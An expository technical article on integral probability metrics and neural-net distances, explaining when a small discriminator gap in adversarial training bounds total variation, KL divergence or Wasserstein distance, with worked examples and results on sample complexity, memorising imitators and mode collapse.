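# When neural-network distances control KL divergence, total variation or Wasserstein distance

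## Distances between distributions and what a discriminator measures

A distance between probability distributions measures how differently two random sources behave. Machine-learning researchers need one when they train a model to copy a source that they can observe only through samples. The same two sources can be nearly identical under one distance and as far apart as possible under another. In adversarial training, the distance comes from a second neural network, the discriminator, which scores samples to separate originals from copies. A small distance means that no network of that kind separates them well. It does not by itself guarantee that the sources are close in Wasserstein distance, total variation or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measures that statisticians normally use. Since 2017, theorists have found conditions under which it does.

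*DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model adversarially to write the user's side of conversations with a mental health support chatbot, so that developers could look for the chatbot's failures without exposing real people to them. The real users are the *demonstrator*, whose behaviour the model should copy, and p is the distribution of what they write. The language model is the *imitator*, with distribution q. Zhu and colleagues first fine-tuned the imitator on real conversations and used it to generate sessions. They then trained a *discriminator*, a smaller network that reads a session and outputs, after each user message, a probability that the session is real. Where a message lowered that probability the most, they sampled eight alternatives and trained the imitator to prefer the one with the best score. Each later round started with a fresh discriminator, whose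 simulated training sessions came only from the updated imitator. The goal is a discriminator accuracy of 50%, which random guessing achieves on an even mix of real and simulated sessions, and three rounds lowered the accuracy sharply.

The demonstrator can itself be a model. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small student models to copy GPT-5-Chat, a proprietary model from which they could collect only text. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps the same pairing of student and discriminator. The older literature on images usually calls the imitator a *generator*, a network that turns random noise into samples and so defines a distribution. A learner can reach only the distributions that its network can express, which form the *generator class*, G. The scoring functions that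 the discriminator's network can express form the *discriminator class*, F. What we can conclude from a discriminator's failure depends on both classes.

### One formula, several distances

Take a function f that gives each sample a score. Average it over samples from p, average it again over samples from q, and subtract. An *integral probability metric* (IPM) is the largest gap that any function in F produces:

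d_F(p, q) = max over f in F of | E_p[f] − E_q[f] |

Here E_p[f] is the average of f under p. If no function attains the maximum, the value is the least upper bound of the gaps.

Suppose f guesses the source of a sample, outputting 1 for "demonstrator" and 0 for "imitator", and half the samples come from each source. The guess is right with probability ½ + ½(E_p[f] − E_q[f]), so an accuracy of 51% corresponds to a gap of 0.02. In *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) proved a general version of this relation, in which the IPM is the negative of the lowest risk that a suitable classifier can reach using rules from F.

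The maximum in the formula matters because a single fixed function tests only one average. Chi and colleagues saw this problem when they froze the discriminator and kept training the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (word pieces), far from anything the teacher model would write. The problem did not appear over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept training alongside the student. The gap that a trained discriminator achieves is still only a lower estimate of the IPM, since training may miss the best function in F.

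Different choices of F give different distances. When F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the IPM is *total variation* (TV). The best function equals 1 wherever p gives more probability than q does and 0 elsewhere, so TV is also the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any one event. TV ranges from 0 to 1 in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002), a survey of ten such measures. Sriperumbudur and colleagues allow function values from −1 to 1, which doubles TV, so constants in published bounds differ by a factor of two depending on the convention.

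*Wasserstein distance* (W1) is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Kantorovich and Rubinstein's theorem shows that W1 is also an IPM, with F the set of all 1-Lipschitz functions, meaning functions whose values at any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs. Unlike TV, W1 depends on a choice of distance between samples, which is fairly arbitrary for text. If any two different strings are one unit apart, W1 equals TV. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) notes this for discrete spaces in general.

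When F is a set of neural networks of bounded size, the IPM is a *neural-net distance*. The name comes from *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017), which used networks with outputs between 0 and 1 and a capped number of parameters. Adversarial training uses this kind of distance in practice, even when its stated target is different. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017), for example, set out to minimise W1. Because searching all 1-Lipschitz functions is infeasible, it trained a network and clipped each weight to a small range such as −0.01 to 0.01. Clipping makes every network in the class K-Lipschitz for some constant K, meaning its output changes by at most K times the distance between inputs. The class is still far smaller than the set of all K-Lipschitz functions.

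Researchers accept the smaller class partly because the distances defined by larger classes are hard to estimate from samples. For example, two sets of a thousand points drawn from the same continuous distribution have no point in common, so the TV between them is 1, and drawing more points does not help. By contrast, Arora and colleagues proved that the value of a neural-net distance on samples comes close to its true value once the number of samples exceeds the number of discriminator parameters by a moderate factor.

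### Why KL divergence is not an IPM

KL divergence is the average, under p, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

KL(p‖q) = E_p[ log p(x) − log q(x) ]

With enough data, ordinary likelihood training, which adjusts a model to give high probability to the demonstrator's samples, amounts to minimising this quantity. KL depends on the order of p and q. If p is a fair coin and q is a coin that always lands heads, then KL(p‖q) is infinite, because p produces tails and q never does, while KL(q‖p) is log 2, about 0.69. Swapping p and q leaves an IPM unchanged, because an IPM takes the absolute value of a difference. KL also violates the triangle inequality, which every IPM satisfies.

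The sum KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) is symmetric, but it is still not an IPM. Both KL and this sum are φ-divergences, which average a convex function of the density ratio. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that TV, up to a constant factor, is the only non-trivial φ-divergence that is also an IPM, so no choice of F makes the IPM formula equal to KL or to the symmetric sum.

KL does have a formula with test functions, the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which Birmpa and Hall (2026), in *Graph-Informed Adversarial Modeling*, use for adversarial training:

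KL(p‖q) = max over bounded f of ( E_p[f] − log E_q[e^f] )

The second term is the logarithm of an average exponential, whereas an IPM uses a plain average. Birmpa and Hall note that the exponential penalises large scores heavily and emphasises rare events where the distributions disagree. TV does not depend on how the disagreement is spread over outcomes. Gibbs and Su illustrate this by comparing two distributions on ten points with the uniform distribution. One puts 0.6 on a single point and 0.1 on each of four others, and the other puts 0.2 on each of five points. Both are at TV distance 0.5 from uniform, but their KL divergences from uniform are about 1.08 and 0.69.

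### Two point masses

These distances can give very different values for the same pair of distributions. For example, let p put all its probability on 0 and q put all its probability on a small positive number ε.

Turning p into q moves all the mass a distance ε, so W1 = ε. The 1-Lipschitz function f(x) = x attains this value, since its means under p and q differ by ε. The event "the sample equals 0" has probability 1 under p and 0 under q, so TV = 1, the largest possible value, however small ε is. KL is infinite in both orders, since each distribution gives positive probability to an outcome that has probability 0 under the other.

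The outputs of a discriminator with Lipschitz constant K differ by at most Kε between 0 and ε. With ε = 0.001 and K = 10, the gap is at most 0.01, so a guesser who uses the output as the probability of choosing one distribution is right at most 50.5% of the time, even though the two distributions have no outcome in common. To separate them perfectly with outputs between 0 and 1, the network would need a slope of 1/ε, here 1,000.

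Arjovsky and colleagues use a two-dimensional version of this example, with one uniform distribution on a vertical line segment and another on the same segment shifted sideways by θ. Again W1 = |θ|, while TV = 1 and KL is infinite for every nonzero θ. They count this in favour of W1 as a training target, because it falls smoothly as the segments approach each other, while TV and KL stay constant until the segments coincide. The example also shows that a small W1 does not imply a small TV.

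### From strong distances to weak ones

Enlarging F can only raise the maximum in the IPM formula. If every function in F also belongs to a larger class F′, then d_F ≤ d_F′. This settles one direction completely. A discriminator with outputs between 0 and 1 belongs to the class that defines TV, so

neural-net distance ≤ TV.

Dividing a K-Lipschitz network by K gives a 1-Lipschitz function, so for a class of such networks

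neural-net distance ≤ K × W1.

Two older inequalities link the strong distances to one another. Pinsker's inequality, with KL in natural logarithms, is

TV ≤ √(KL/2),

and it holds for either order of p and q because TV is symmetric. The second applies when the space of samples has a finite diameter D, the largest distance between any two samples:

W1 ≤ D × TV.

On a space of diameter D, W1 is at most D times TV, because TV equals the smallest fraction of probability mass that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and no mass has to move further than D. For example, if the KL divergence is 0.02, Pinsker's inequality gives a TV of at most 0.1. W1 is then at most 0.1 on a space of diameter 1. The same TV bound means that no discriminator can exceed 55% accuracy, whatever its size or training time.

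None of these steps can be reversed in general. The point masses have a tiny W1 and maximal TV. If p produces some output once in a thousand samples, q never produces it, and everything else is identical, TV is 0.001 but KL(p‖q) is infinite. On finite sets, however, Gibbs and Su show that TV ≤ W1/d_min, where d_min is the smallest distance between two different samples. Texts of limited length form a finite set, and if the distance between two texts is the number of single-token edits separating them, d_min is 1 and W1 controls TV. A sensible metric can therefore remove the point-mass problem for text, but the size of the discriminator class remains an obstacle.

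### From the neural-net distance back

The hard direction is the reverse one. Given that a neural-net distance is small, how large can W1, TV or KL still be?

If the class F is too poor, d_F can be 0 however large W1 and TV are. Suppose F contains only the function f(x) = x and its negative. Let p give −1 and 1 probability one half each, and let q always give 0. Both averages are 0, so d_F = 0, while W1 = 1 and TV = 1. Adding the function x² to F would reveal the difference, since its average is 1 under p and 0 under q. Real networks are much richer, but Arora and colleagues showed that they have the same problem, since a distribution on a moderate number of sampled points can lie within a small neural-net distance of a rich continuous one.

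A weak discriminator class can be enough if the generator class is restricted. Suppose G contains only point masses on the line, and the demonstrator is also a point mass. The average of x then identifies the distribution, so d_F equals W1 even with the one-function class that failed above. But d_F still does not control TV, which is 1 for any two distinct point masses, however close they are. Results that use d_F to bound a stronger distance therefore come with conditions on F, G and the demonstrator, and apply to a specified distance.

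The weakest guarantee is that two distributions at distance zero are equal, which Birmpa and Hall call the divergence property. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) proved in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* that this property holds whenever weighted sums of functions in F can approximate every bounded continuous function. This condition is mild, since on a closed and bounded region it is already met by the class of networks with a single rectified linear neuron, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise.

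Zhang and colleagues proved a stronger result under the same condition. If the neural-net distances from a sequence of imitators to the demonstrator tend to zero, the imitators converge weakly to the demonstrator. *Weak convergence* means that the average of every bounded continuous function under the imitators tends to its average under the demonstrator. It does not imply that TV tends to zero. For example, point masses at 1, ½, ⅓ and so on converge weakly to a point mass at 0, but the TV to the limit is 1 at every step.

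The strongest kind of statement is a numerical bound, such as "if the neural-net distance is at most 0.01, then W1 is at most 0.2". Zhang and colleagues stress that a neural-net distance and a standard distance can agree on which sequences converge while the ratio between them is unbounded. A numerical bound matters most to anyone training a model, because training stops at some positive neural-net distance with one particular imitator. The weaker statements, about equality at zero or behaviour in the limit, do not bound how far that imitator is from its demonstrator.

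The choice of distance affects what we can infer from a successful imitation. TV bounds the change in probability of every event. If a demonstrator never leaks a password and the imitator is within 0.01 of it in TV, the imitator leaks one in at most 1% of samples. The same bound holds for any other harmful act the demonstrator never commits, including acts nobody thought to list, though 1% is too weak for acts that must stay rarer than one in a million. A neural-net distance of 0.01 bounds only the differences between the two distributions' averages of functions in F. It limits password leaks if some function in F detects them, and otherwise it may not limit them at all.

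Researchers sometimes narrow F on purpose. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to fix bugs, rewarding patches that pass the tests and look human-written to a discriminator. The discriminator receives the problem, the faulty program and the proposed fix, but not the model's preceding reasoning. For story writing, it receives a compressed description of each story. These restrictions are reasonable because a discriminator on raw text can rely on verbosity or formatting. But in the bug-fixing task no function in F depends on the reasoning, so two models that produce the same patches are at distance zero even if their reasoning is entirely different.

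## Why a small neural-net distance can hide a large difference

Damani and colleagues deliberately withheld part of each output from their discriminator. Limiting a discriminator's size can also hide differences, even when it receives every sample in full. Arora and colleagues proved this in 2017 with the same theorem that shows a neural-net distance can be measured from samples.

### A distribution and its own sample

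Let p be the d-dimensional normal distribution N(0, I/d), which has mean zero and variance 1/d in every coordinate. When d is large, a draw from p has length close to 1. Draw m points from p, and let p̂ be the distribution that picks one of those points uniformly at random. Someone who trains a model on m examples works with p̂ because they do not have access to p.

Arora and colleagues proved that p and p̂ are far apart by two standard measures. One is the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which the original generative adversarial network (GAN) minimises if its discriminator can be any function. It is the average of KL(p‖M) and KL(p̂‖M), where M is the equal mixture of p and p̂. For every m it equals log 2, its maximum possible value, because p gives probability zero to any finite set of points. The other is W1, which is at least 1.1 for any m that grows polynomially in d, once d is large.

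The W1 bound follows from how far apart random points lie in high dimensions. The squared distance between two independent draws from p averages 2, so they are usually about 1.41 apart, and the spread around that value shrinks as d grows. The probability that a fresh draw lies within 1.2 of any of the m sample points is at most m times a number exponentially small in d. Turning p into p̂ therefore requires moving almost all of the mass by 1.2 or more. For d = 1,000, a standard tail bound for the chi-squared distribution shows that two draws lie within 1.2 of each other with probability at most 3 in 100 billion. With a million sample points, the probability that a fresh draw lies that close to any of them is less than 1 in 30,000. Under W1, a million exact samples from p are therefore a worse approximation to p than a model that always outputs the zero vector, which is at distance at most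 1 from p.

This matters in training because the learner can compare only samples. If the imitator is perfect, so that q = p, the two samples p̂ and q̂ are still at W1 distance 1.1 or more and at the maximal JS divergence, log 2. If the imitator has memorised the training set, so that q = p̂, the samples look nearly identical while the true W1 is above 1. Blurring every sample point with Gaussian noise leaves the JS divergence within 1/m of log 2 unless the noise is fairly large. More data helps only in enormous amounts. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows this for W2, a variant of W1 that averages squared distances. With polynomially many samples, W2 stays above a constant in every dimension. It vanishes when the number of samples reaches exp(d log d), which is 10 to the power 3,000 for d = 1,000.

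### How many samples a neural-net distance needs

A neural-net distance behaves much better. Write n for the number of parameters in the discriminator. Arora and colleagues work with a slightly more general distance, which passes the discriminator's output through a concave function φ before averaging:

d_{F,φ}(p, q) = max over D in F of ( E_p[φ(D)] + E_q[φ(1 − D)] ) − 2φ(½)

With φ(t) = t this is the ordinary neural-net distance, provided F contains 1 − D whenever it contains D. Suppose φ takes values between −Δ and Δ and has slope at most L_φ. Suppose also that moving the discriminator's parameters by a distance r changes its output on any input by at most L·r. Then there is a universal constant c such that, for samples of size

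m ≥ c · n · Δ² · log(L · L_φ · n / ε) / ε²,

the inequality | d(p̂, q̂) − d(p, q) | ≤ ε holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−n).

The bound does not depend on the dimension d. The constant L can grow exponentially with the number of layers, but only its logarithm enters the bound, so depth adds little to the required sample size. The choice of φ matters more. The logarithmic loss of the original GAN is unbounded, and practitioners often replace it with φ(t) = log(δ + (1 − δ)t) for a small δ. With δ = 0.01, Δ² is about 21, so the bound requires at least 21 times as many samples as for φ(t) = t. Arora and colleagues also showed that the guarantee covers every imitator along a training run, even though the learner reuses the same demonstrator samples throughout.

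### The memorising imitator

As an intermediate step, the proof shows that the neural-net distance between p and its own sample p̂ is at most ε for m as large as above. So an imitator that memorises m draws from the demonstrator and only repeats them at random is within ε of the demonstrator in this distance.

For a discriminator with a million parameters, ε = 0.1, and c, Δ, L and L_φ all equal to 1, m is 10⁶ × log(10⁷) × 100, or about 1.6 billion. If an imitator repeats 1.6 billion stored points, every such discriminator has a gap of at most 0.1, so its accuracy is at most 55% on an even mix of demonstrator and imitator outputs. Yet for the Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, TV is 1 and KL is infinite in both orders. W1 is still above 1.1, because a fresh draw has less than a 5% chance of landing within 1.2 of any stored point. If the demonstrator instead chose evenly among 2⁵⁰ distinct outputs,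 the imitator could produce at most about one in 700,000 of them.

The distance from x to the nearest memorised point is a 1-Lipschitz function that distinguishes this imitator from the demonstrator. It equals 0 on everything the imitator produces and exceeds 1.2 on more than 95% of the demonstrator's draws. But a network that computes it directly has to store 1.6 billion points with 1,000 coordinates each, and the network here has a million parameters.

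Giving the discriminator more of the demonstrator's data does not help. The bound already compares p̂ with the exact averages under p, so the obstacle is capacity. Nor would a check for copied training data catch the problem, since the memorised points can be fresh draws that appear nowhere in the training set. A larger discriminator could store the points, but a larger imitator could then memorise more of them. (Other counterexamples need no memorising at all: under cryptographic assumptions, *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* extends the problem to training with unlimited data.)

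Arora and colleagues construct a generator network that behaves like this. They assume that a network of size n can output any single point, and take a mixture of roughly n·log(n/ε)/ε² such networks. They then combine the mixture into one network with one extra layer, which uses part of the random input to pick a component and switches the others off with large negative inputs. The construction works for any demonstrator, but its parameter count grows like n², which comes to about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ in the example. It proves that a nearly unbeatable imitator exists but gives no reason to think gradient descent would find this one.

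### The covering argument

For a fixed discriminator, the chance that its average over m independent samples differs from its true average by more than ε/4 falls exponentially in ε²m/Δ². But training picks the discriminator after seeing the samples, so the bound has to hold for infinitely many discriminators at once. This is why the number of samples needed depends on the number of parameters.

It is enough to check a finite set of discriminators. Take a grid of parameter settings so fine that every possible setting lies within ε/(8·L·L_φ) of a grid point. The logarithm of the number of grid points is at most about n·log(L·L_φ·n/ε). The failure probabilities summed over the grid stay small if ε²m/Δ² exceeds that logarithm by a constant factor, which is the condition on m. The error at each grid point is then at most ε/4. Moving from any other discriminator to a nearby one on the grid changes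 the true average and the sample average by at most ε/8 each, so the total error is at most ε/4 + ε/8 + ε/8 = ε/2. Adding the errors for p and q gives at most ε.

Counting parameters is a crude way to measure a class. A finer measure is *Rademacher complexity*, which Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, use for the same purpose. Draw m points x₁, …, x_m from p and flip a fair coin for each, giving signs s₁, …, s_m equal to +1 or −1. Then

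R_m(F, p) = the average of max over f in F of | (1/m) Σ s_i f(x_i) |

The coins split one sample into two random groups, and the maximum over F is roughly half the neural-net distance between them. Both groups come from p, so any distance between them is due to chance. A class that can fit every labelling of the sample with outputs 0 and 1 has a complexity R_m of about ½, so its distances on samples of that size are uninformative. Bai and colleagues proved that the expected error from using samples of size m is at most 4 times the largest R_m over the generator class.

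Rademacher complexity can stay small when the parameter count is large, because it depends on the size of the weights. For single rectified linear neurons with weight vectors of length at most 1, and m samples from the Gaussian N(0, I/d), the complexity is at most a constant times 1/√m in any dimension. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar bounds for deep networks with controlled weight norms, which remain meaningful with more parameters than samples. Discriminators trained on modest datasets usually have more parameters than samples. For a million-parameter network and the about 200,000 photographs in CelebA, a standard dataset of celebrity faces, the bound based on parameter count gives no guarantee.

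### Strong discriminators overfit and weak ones miss modes

By definition, d_F(p, p̂) is the largest difference, over all functions in F, between a function's average under p and its average under p̂, the empirical distribution of a sample. So if m samples are enough to estimate the average of every function in F, a model that only repeats those m samples has a small neural-net distance from p. This holds for any class F, neural or not, whatever its size.

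Bai and colleagues describe the result as a dilemma. With a powerful class, such as all 1-Lipschitz functions, the sample distance is large even for a perfect imitator, yet an imitator can reduce it to zero by memorising the training set. A weak class makes the sample distance accurate, but an imitator can then score well while omitting most of the demonstrator's *modes*, the separate clusters of typical outputs. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) notes a practical version of this in Wasserstein GANs, where a critic (the discriminator) strong enough to approximate W1 would overfit the training set if trained to convergence.

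As Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the distance can be small either because q is close to p or because F is too weak to distinguish them.

There are two ways to resist this conclusion. The first is to argue that training may avoid the memorising imitator, even though it is possible. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) recounts evidence that generative networks memorise their data when it is scarce and stop doing so as it grows. It also recounts an argument that they do this without exponentially many samples because they have a built-in bias towards smooth functions. But then the networks and their training would prevent memorisation, not the neural-net distance. The second way is to exclude the memorising imitator from G, so that F has to separate only the distributions the learner can produce, a condition that Bai and colleagues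 call restricted approximability.

### Three gaps between a reported score and a strong distance

When someone reports that a discriminator reached a gap of only 0.02, that number is several steps away from any strong distance between p and q:

discriminator's score → d_F(p̂, q̂) → d_F(p, q) → W1, TV or KL

The arrows mark a search gap, a sampling gap and a class gap. Jiao and colleagues similarly split a trained network's error into optimisation, statistical and approximation error. They note that analyses built around a function class often assume zero optimisation error.

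Because of the search gap, a trained discriminator's score is only a lower bound on the distance between the samples. An imperfect search therefore makes the imitator look better than it should, whereas in ordinary learning it makes the loss higher than it needs to be.

The theorem bounds the sampling gap. In a particular run, sampling can raise or lower the measured distance, but on average it raises it, because the maximum over F also fits noise in the samples. Scoring a finished discriminator on fresh samples removes this upward bias. With 10,000 fresh samples from each source and outputs between 0 and 1, the standard error of the difference in mean outputs is at most about 0.007. A held-out accuracy of 60% is then solid evidence that the neural-net distance, and therefore TV, is at least about 0.2. A held-out accuracy of 50% shows only that this discriminator failed to distinguish the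 sources.

The class gap is the distance that remains even when data and search are both perfect. The memorising imitator has this kind of gap, which in general has no bound.

The search gap alone can make learning fail. *Are GANs Truly Distributive Learners?* (Aiylam, Alam and Wang, 2018) describes an experiment by Jerry Li, Aleksander Mądry and colleagues in which the learner chooses two means to match an even mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1. The discriminators were indicator functions of two disjoint intervals, which are suited to computing TV between such mixtures. When the experimenters recomputed the best intervals at every step, the learner always converged to the right means. When they updated the means and intervals together by gradient steps, the learner sometimes converged, but often both means collapsed onto one value or the gradients vanished.

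Measurements on images support this. WGAN-GP, a popular method, trains a critic with a penalty on slopes that differ from 1. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) found that the WGAN-GP loss is not a meaningful approximation of W1, because the trained critic is far from the optimal one. It also argues that this failure is why the generators are good, since W1 between images depends on pixel differences, which match human perception poorly. The finding does not show how much of the error comes from the search gap and how much from the class gap, since the optimal critic may not be in F. *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* (2022) made the total shortfall easier to measure by constructing pairs of distributions with known W1, including distributions over small photographs.

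Bai and colleagues conjecture that, in practice, the poor diversity of GANs comes more from imperfect optimisation (the search gap) than from any statistical limit. Engineers tune GAN training to keep the generator and discriminator in balance, so the reported loss is often not the optimised distance, and a separately trained discriminator can often tell a GAN's images from real ones.

### The birthday-paradox test

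In 2017 it was an open question whether real GANs lose diversity, and Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, proposed a simple test. A sample of about √N from a distribution spread evenly over N outputs is quite likely to contain a repeat, just as 23 people are likely to include two with the same birthday. Arora and Zhang generated a batch of images, used an automatic similarity measure to pick out the 20 closest pairs, and looked through those pairs for near-duplicates.

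On CelebA, batches of about 400 faces from a standard convolutional GAN (DCGAN) contained a near-duplicate at least half the time, which suggests the model produces fewer than 400² = 160,000 distinct faces, below the size of the training set. For ALI, a model trained with an additional inference network, this took batches of 1,000, suggesting about a million distinct faces. When a GAN was trained on a dataset of small photographs, duplicates appeared within 50 images of cars or frogs. The duplicates did not resemble their nearest training images, so copying the training set was not the cause. Diversity grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, as expected if the discriminator's capacity were the limit, though Arora and Zhang called this a crude first test.

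*Do GANs learn the distribution?*, a later version by Arora, Risteski and Zhang, added a proof that ALI's type of training cannot rule out severe loss of diversity either. *Theoretical limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) shows that a near-optimal solution can produce a finite set of outputs whose size grows more slowly than the square of the discriminator's size.

A known weakness of the test is that one very common image produces repeats even if the rest of the distribution is vast. *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse* (2021) judged that the test catches severe collapse but does not measure how well a generator captures the true distribution. The estimated number of distinct images also depends on what counts as a duplicate. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) replaced the human judge with a face-recognition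 network and estimated about 60,000 distinct faces for its own model, three times the size of its training set. *An Assessment of GANs for Identity-related Applications* (2020) estimated that the identities produced by StyleGAN, a later and much better face generator, covered 12% or 22% of the real range, depending on the matching threshold. For StyleGAN3, *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models* (2023) put the upper limit at 1.43 million identities under a strict threshold and 562 under a very loose one.

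These counts do not show which gap allowed the repetition to go undetected. Limited capacity might explain it, but the theorem gives no reason to expect so with this few faces. With constants set to 1, it guarantees that 1.6 billion memorised points fool every discriminator with a million parameters, whereas the DCGAN had at most 160,000 distinct faces, ten thousand times fewer. A discriminator of the same size, trained to its optimum, might have detected the repetition.

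## Bounding Wasserstein distance with simple discriminators

On a bounded region, a small neural-net distance bounds the Wasserstein distance W1, even when the discriminator is a single neuron. For arbitrary distributions, this bound weakens so quickly with dimension that it is nearly useless in 100 dimensions. For special families such as Gaussians, the same discriminator gives a strong bound.

### From one neuron to every continuous function

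The divergence property holds if weighted sums of functions in F can approximate every bounded continuous function. Zhang and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose every function in F has the same average under p and q. Averages are linear, so every weighted sum of these functions, plus a constant, also has the same average under both. Take any bounded continuous function g and such a sum that stays within ε of it everywhere. Replacing g by the sum changes each average by at most ε, so the averages of g under p and q differ by at most 2ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the averages are equal. Distributions that agree on the average of every bounded continuous function are identical, so p = q.

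On a closed and bounded region, the condition is also necessary. If the weighted sums cannot approximate some continuous function arbitrarily closely, then by the Hahn–Banach theorem there are two different distributions that F cannot separate. The class containing only f(x) = x and its negative fails because its weighted sums are all straight lines.

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) neuron computes max(v·x + b, 0) for a weight vector v and a bias b. Weighted sums of these neurons are networks with one wide hidden layer, and they can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. The same is true of almost any other activation function if v and b can be arbitrarily large, but training keeps them bounded. Zhang and colleagues point out that sums of ReLU neurons can still approximate any continuous function under this restriction. Multiplying v and b by 10 multiplies a ReLU neuron's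 output by 10, so a large coefficient in the sum can replace large weights inside the neuron. Sigmoid and tanh neurons do not scale in this way, and their sums cannot approximate some continuous functions when v and b are bounded.

### The price of a test function

This argument covers only a distance of exactly zero. For a positive distance, what matters is how much total weight a function needs. The *variation norm* of g is the smallest possible total |w₁| + |w₂| + … when we write g as a constant plus a weighted sum w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … of functions in F. Each f_i has a gap of at most d_F, so

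| E_p[g] − E_q[g] | ≤ (variation norm of g) × d_F(p, q).

In one dimension, |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), so its variation norm is at most 2. If the one-neuron distance is 0.01, the averages of |x| under p and q differ by at most 0.02. The next section applies the same inequality to the log density ratio to bound KL.

W1 requires a bound on the gap of every 1-Lipschitz function, and many of these are not finite sums of neurons. Zhang and colleagues therefore approximate. Let ε(r) be the smallest error with which a function of variation norm at most r approximates g. The approximating function has a gap of at most r·d_F, and the error adds at most ε(r) under each distribution. This holds for every r, so we can choose the best one:

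| E_p[g] − E_q[g] | ≤ the minimum over r ≥ 0 of ( 2ε(r) + r·d_F ).

A zigzag function on the interval from 0 to 1 shows the trade-off between approximation error and weight. Its slope alternates between 1 and −1, with 100 kinks, so its height is about 0.01. Each kink changes the slope by 2. A neuron whose weights (v, b) have length 1 changes the slope by at most 1, so an exact representation needs a total weight of at least 200. If d_F is 0.001, the exact representation gives a bound no better than 0.2, while approximating the zigzag by a constant uses no weight, has an error of 0.005 and gives a bound of 0.01. If d_F is 10⁻⁶, the exact representation gives the better bound, about 0.0003.

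Suppose ε(r) falls like r^(−κ) for some κ > 0. Choosing r = d_F^(−1/(κ+1)) makes both terms, and so the whole bound, of order d_F^(κ/(κ+1)).

For 1-Lipschitz functions on the unit ball in d dimensions, κ is 2/(d+1). Zhang and colleagues took this rate, with an extra logarithmic factor, from earlier work by Francis Bach. Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU^k neural networks*, removed the logarithm. Substituting κ gives

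W1(p, q) ≤ C_d × d_F(p, q)^(2/(d+3)),

where F contains the single ReLU neurons with weights of length 1 and C_d depends only on the dimension. Zhang and colleagues state the bound for the bounded-Lipschitz distance, whose test functions must also stay between −1 and 1. On the unit ball this distance equals W1, because subtracting f(0) from a 1-Lipschitz function f brings its values into that range and does not change its gap.

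The exponent is small because approximating general Lipschitz functions takes a large total weight. With constants set to 1, approximating all of them to within 0.1 takes a total weight of about 300,000 in 10 dimensions and about 10⁵⁰ in 100 dimensions. Smoother test functions need far less. Yang and Zhou proved that functions with more than (d+3)/2 bounded derivatives all have variation norms below a fixed constant, so their gaps are at most a constant times d_F. In 100 dimensions, this condition requires at least 52 bounded derivatives.

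### How much one-dimensional projections reveal

A better proof might conceivably give a better exponent. The output of a ReLU neuron depends on x only through v·x, the position of x along one line. This links the neuron to the *max-sliced distance*, which we compute by projecting both distributions onto a line, finding W1 between the two one-dimensional results, and taking the largest value over all directions. Bobkov and Götze (2024), in *Quantified Cramér-Wold Continuity Theorem for the Kantorovich Transport Distance*, proved that on the unit ball

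W1(p, q) ≤ 18 × (max-sliced distance)^(2/(d+2)).

Bobkov and Götze's proof uses Fourier transforms. The Fourier transform of a distribution at a frequency vector t depends only on the distribution's projection onto t. If every projection of p is within M of the same projection of q, the two transforms differ by at most 2M|t|. They then add independent noise of size ε to both distributions, which changes W1 by at most 2ε and damps frequencies above roughly 1/ε. The remaining frequencies contribute about M·ε^(−d/2) to the bound. The sum is smallest when ε is about M^(2/(d+2)), which gives the exponent in the theorem.

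They also showed that no exponent above 2/d is possible, by comparing a distribution with n samples drawn from it, as in the example of the memorising imitator. For the uniform distribution in three or more dimensions, W1 shrinks only like n^(−1/d), while the max-sliced distance shrinks like n^(−1/2). That left the best exponent between 2/(d+2) and 2/d. *Nearly Sharp Comparison Results for Sliced and Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (Niles-Weed and Shkrob, August 2026) then proved that 2/(d+2) cannot be improved in any dimension d ≥ 2.

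They constructed distributions that differ by many thin perturbations in spread-out directions. In the informal version of the argument, the building block is a "pancake", a Gaussian distribution with thickness ρ in one direction u and a larger width r in all the others. Two mixtures of such pancakes, with the components shifted by at most ρ along u, can agree in their first d + 1 moments (average powers) while W1 between them is still about ρ. Projecting onto u preserves the full difference, but projecting onto a direction at an angle well above ρ/r from u mixes in the width of the pancake, which blurs the difference until almost nothing is left.

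We repeat this for about (r/ρ)^(d−1) directions, with an angle of at least ρ/r between any two. Let p be the average of the first mixtures and q the average of the second. Any line we project onto is nearly parallel to only a few of these directions, and each direction has only about (ρ/r)^(d−1) of the probability. The max-sliced distance is therefore about ρ × (ρ/r)^(d−1). If the pancakes hardly overlap, moving mass between pancakes for different directions does not make the transport much shorter, so W1 is still about ρ.

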